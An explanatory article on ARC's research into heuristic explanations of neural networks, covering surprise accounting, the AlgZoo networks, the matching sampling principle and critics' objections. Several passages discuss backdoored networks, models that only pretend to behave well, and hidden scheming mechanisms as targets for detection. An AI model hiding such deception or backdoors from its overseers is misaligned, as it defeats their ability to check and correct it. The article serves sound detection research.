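An explanation E and the behaviour B together cannot be more likely than B alone, so when the probabilities are exact, no explanation can have a lower total than giving none. For the circuit, the exact totals are 4.3 bits with no explanation, 4.3 bits with the final OR, and 23 bits with the complete explanation. An explanation can lower the total only if the second term, the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation, comes from an estimator that leaves something out.

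The best reply is that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) intends the second term to work this way. ARC wants a heuristic estimator to incorporate the arguments it receives and add none of its own. Without any arguments, it has no basis for linking the outputs for different inputs. The 256 bits then measure the information that the estimator lacks and a good explanation supplies.

A fact about the whole class also does not explain why this particular circuit works. In about two in five of the circuits that always output TRUE, a single input guarantees that output. One value of the input forces the top half to be TRUE, and the other value forces the bottom half to be TRUE. Hilton's circuit cannot work this way because its halves are exact opposites, so the single input would have to determine the output of each half by itself, but each half depends on all eight inputs. Only about 1 in 3,200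 of the always-TRUE circuits have halves that are exact opposites.

This reply shows that the 23-bit explanation contains something the 1-in-20 count lacks, but not that including it improves the score. The calculation of q does not use the gates of the given circuit. Under ARC's rule that steps independent of a model's parameters add no surprise, the calculation adds no bits, and it brings the total down to 4.3 bits. To rank the 23-bit explanation first, ARC would have to exclude arguments about the class as a whole.

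Hilton gives a rule of thumb for when a coincidence needs an explanation. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that ought to happen 1% of the time, about 10 of the 1,024 possibilities should turn out that way, so there is nothing to explain. Specifying a circuit takes 45 bits. If the outputs were coin flips, we would expect none of the 2^45 circuits to be always TRUE, but about 1.7 trillion are. Part of the reason for the excess is that small circuits of this shape cannot produce random-looking lists of outputs. Once we allow for that, finding another always-TRUE circuit is not much of a coincidence.

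ARC's revised conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. It uses a behaviour that should be rare even among random circuits, which is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and each has a chance of about 2^−n of producing such an output, so the chance that none does is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, that is almost 1,500 bits of surprise. ARC acknowledges that the true share of circuits with this behaviour is much larger, since a circuit that negates every bit has it. But computer scientists conjecture that deep random reversible circuits are hard to tell apart from random permutations, which would make the behaviour rare. Hilton has said that if the behaviour turned out not to be rare, ARC would have to abandon its conjecture.

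## Scoring trained networks

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned to adjust the free parameters of a generic explanation as a network trains, to minimize total surprise. For a realistic network, these parameters might belong to a variational autoencoder, a second network that learns a compressed description of the first one's activations. ARC expected to have to adjust them during training so that the explanation could account for how training had selected the network, including any backdoor someone had planted. Researchers would then use the explanation to check the network for desired properties, and could also use it for mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs that the network handles well for an unusual reason.

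For properties that nobody has confirmed, researchers could follow Hilton's suggestion and start from what sampling can establish. If a network does nothing harmful on a million random inputs, they would look for the best explanation of a failure rate below one in a million, then use it to estimate how likely failure really is. They could also explain the network's average loss (the error that training reduces) and then "fine-tune" the explanation on the rare cases. Hilton added that, for rare events, ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting. ARC has since adopted a different measure as its main one.

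### A 40-bit explanation

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. A neuron whose result would be negative outputs 0 instead.

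One of these networks has 10 parameters, and its task is to pick the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 normally distributed inputs. Let Δ be its score for the second position minus its score for the first, so Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but differ from wedge to wedge.

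ARC's explanation checks these facts:

| Fact | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in each of 4 wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ are equal to within 1 part in 2^11, in each of 2 wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC first rescales the hidden neurons to put the network in a standard form. This adds no bits, because it works for any weights. The first 14 bits fix the arrangement of the wedges and make both coefficients positive. If x₀ and x₁ have opposite signs, this guarantees the right answer. If they have the same sign, the answer is still right in the four wedges where ARC compared the coefficients, because the larger coefficient multiplies the number further from zero.

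Errors can occur only in the other two wedges, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. A mismatch of 1 part in 2^11 tilts the network's decision boundary away from that line by about 2^−12 radians in each wedge. The two wedges together therefore contribute about 2^−11 radians of error out of a full circle of 2π, which gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2^11, or about 1 in 12,900. This is very close to the measured rate, so the surprise given the explanation is almost zero.

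ARC considers this a full understanding, but it did not measure the bits of optimization that selected the network. It calls a match with the 40 bits plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges nearly equal. The upper bound from the size of the weights does not help much, since ten 32-bit parameters could hold 320 bits. At least one of the 40 bits also looks redundant, because swapping the two hidden neurons reverses several signs but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The count also depends on the choice of reference class, which is unsettled, since a sign adds exactly 1 bit only if plus and minus were equally likely.

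### Larger networks

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would already take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

Checking region by region fails for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A recurrent network becomes deeper with every number it reads, since it applies the same weights again. ARC's next case reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights could contain at most 13,824 bits of optimization. If each region took only 1 bit to check, an explanation covering 14,000 regions would exceed that limit.

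For this network, whose accuracy is 95.3%, ARC instead looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden neurons. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and another tracks how much the latest number raised that maximum. A third tracks the full maximum minus the latest number. Two more do the same for maximums that leave out one earlier number. These maximums are useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand on this principle, and it was right 99% of the time. But these descriptions cover only 5 of the trained network's 16 neurons, most of the others have denser connections, and the approximation errors grow for the more complex neurons. ARC could not use these findings to estimate the network's accuracy well.

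Readers of the AlgZoo post have since made some progress. One found that four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another set all but the two largest inputs to zero, which raised the accuracy to 100%, and found that removing almost any neuron reduced accuracy sharply. This reader then worked out which neurons stay active after each large input, reducing the network to a separate linear calculation for each pair of positions. These analyses describe much of the mechanism, but neither reader derived the accuracy from the weights.

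In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain the AlgZoo models and that doing so would be a "huge milestone" for the organization. A commenter replied that code in a private repository already computes the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights. The commenter's figure, 0.953019, exactly matches the result of random sampling, which is a reason to doubt the claim. Sampling has random error, so a match to six decimal places would be likely only with well over 100 billion samples. More probably, the method sorts the errors on the sampled inputs into categories, which would reproduce the sampled accuracy whether or not the explanation is right.

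### Squared error against computation

ARC now evaluates most of its estimates by their mean squared error for a given amount of computation, and compares them with random sampling. This measure is easier to work with than total surprise and more relevant to estimating the probability of rare failures. ARC generally considers matching sampling easier than fully understanding a network, but even matching sampling would be a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network. Because one estimate can be close by luck, ARC averages the error over several networks, which it produces by training new ones or adding noise to the weights.

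The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible. As the Alignment Research Center stated it in November 2025, the network's input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. For each context, the task is to estimate the network's average output over x. An estimator receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation of the network that is at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights. The conjecture is that for any architecture there is an estimator, and for any weights an explanation, such that:

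time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time to run the network once)

average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (average over c of the variance over x)

Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs would achieve the same bounds. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be at least as accurate as their average. The context is included because, if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply contain its value.

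The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, the estimate from an uninformative explanation is an average output of 0, and the estimator then finds an output of 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because it has checked only a hundred of the 2^n inputs and its estimate for the rest is still 0. To estimate 1, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1.

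Surprise accounting and squared error can differ on whether an estimate needs more work. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when simple reasoning predicts 50%. Over 2^100 inputs, that gap is far too large to be chance. Suppose someone then discovers that only the first 10 bits affect the output. Now only 1,024 cases matter, and 49% heads in 1,024 coin flips is an ordinary result, so surprise accounting leaves little to explain. But the estimate is still 50%, and its squared error falls only as the estimator checks more of the 1,024 cases.

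Squared error does not penalize the coincidences in an explanation, which surprise accounting was designed to count. The matching sampling principle limits an explanation's length, but it allows the explanation to include the claim that the weights are an unlucky draw, without evidence the estimator could check. Beating sampling also does not show that an explanation is complete, whereas total surprise far above the bits of optimization can reveal a gap. However, measuring squared error against computation includes the work of using an explanation, which the count of bits leaves out.

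### Networks before training

ARC's clearest success under the new measure is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks) with random weights. (Wilson Wu is not the Wu who wrote the max-of-ten draft.) Their method estimates a network's expected output without running it on any input, by carrying averages, variances, covariances and higher-order relations between neurons from one layer to the next. They proved that this is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, for networks with a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, when the error tolerance is sufficiently small.

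In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did, although it often took longer because nobody had optimized the code for the hardware. The advantage was larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the method sometimes used about as much arithmetic as N samples to estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

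The method gets worse as networks get deeper. In June 2026 ARC invited others to improve on it in a contest (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). The first phase used random networks 32 layers deep, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance. So even for untrained networks, the method's advantage over sampling depends on the network's depth and width.

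The method treats the activations as normally distributed, then corrects for the simplest departures from that. Training can make particular complicated departures matter much more, so the estimator would need an explanation that specifies them. The Alignment Research Center compares the project to a proof by induction. The random network is the base case, and the inductive step, which is still missing, would be a way to update the explanation after each small change to the weights.

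### Whether such explanations can be found

When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, he said its plan rested on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. His example is the rate at which the language model GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, which people can measure by running the model but cannot predict by analysing its weights. In mathematics and physics, surprising results of this kind have nearly always turned out to have an explanation, and Christiano thinks neural networks are very likely no different in principle.

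Christiano's second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the surprising patterns they discovered by hand. Gradient descent discovers much more complicated patterns, so perhaps it can also explain them. Christiano put the odds of this at "less than 50-50". He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and thought that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In an interview that Patel published in November as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

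ARC needs a format for explanations before gradient descent can search for them. In a June 2026 account of ARC's research, written in a personal capacity, Mike Winer gives compression as the current best guess. If only one in 2^k possible networks has some easily described property, we can identify such a network by its position in a list of the networks that have it, which takes k fewer bits than writing out the weights. A network that training selected with k bits of optimization should therefore be compressible by roughly k bits.

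However, the shortest description may not be a usable explanation. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so a short program can reproduce them, but only by repeating the entire training. Winer suggests the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. A related idea is to describe a structured set of networks in which the network being explained looks like a random member. ARC could then use estimators that work for typical members of the set, much as it does for random weights.

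This proposal is still far from a working method, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that it works as stated. A network might first scramble its weights with a function that is hard to reverse. The estimator would then need a compressed description of the scrambled result, and a description of the original weights might not provide one. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag". ARC also has no clear definition of "mechanistic", and nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a precise conjecture.

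David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raised a different objection after he left. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to ARC's plans. Matolcsi doubts that every surprising mathematical statement has a short explanation, but he worries more about what he calls empirical regularities. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the reasons for that lie in American politics, where no analysis of the network can find them. Anyone explaining the model has to take some facts like this as given. But if they also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, their explanation can't help detect a model that only pretends to.

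Surprise accounting provides part of an answer. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 possible words and word fragments, so leaving its choice of "Obama" unexplained adds at most about 16 bits. Leaving good behaviour in a million separate tests unexplained could add a million bits, so a good explanation could reduce the total by much more. A mechanism for deception that has not yet affected the model's behaviour is a harder case, because the explanation with the lowest total would leave it out, as it would components whose effects cancel out.

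A defender of the plan argued that training already determines which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive, so a well-designed score for explanations could do the same. Matolcsi replied that training has to find only what improves performance, while ARC's score would also have to make the search explain scheming that does not improve performance, without spending effort on countless other irrelevant details.

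One of ARC's researchers answered that the strongest argument for the work did not depend on the full plan. The researcher argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete reverse-engineering of a network would be. Matolcsi responded that empirical regularities would be a problem even for this goal. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data, but still expected the problem to be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation for purely mathematical cases.

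By June 2026 Winer had a more specific proposal, in which researchers would learn about the data by sampling but analyse the network only mechanistically. They can sample to find out how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, for example, because nothing has optimized the world's data to fool them, whereas training may have optimized the network to do so. In simple cases this approach can already beat sampling alone. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, researchers can estimate the mean from samples and use it to calculate the network's average output. But ARC had spent very little time on the problem, and one of the goals to which Christiano gives a 10% chance is separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes.
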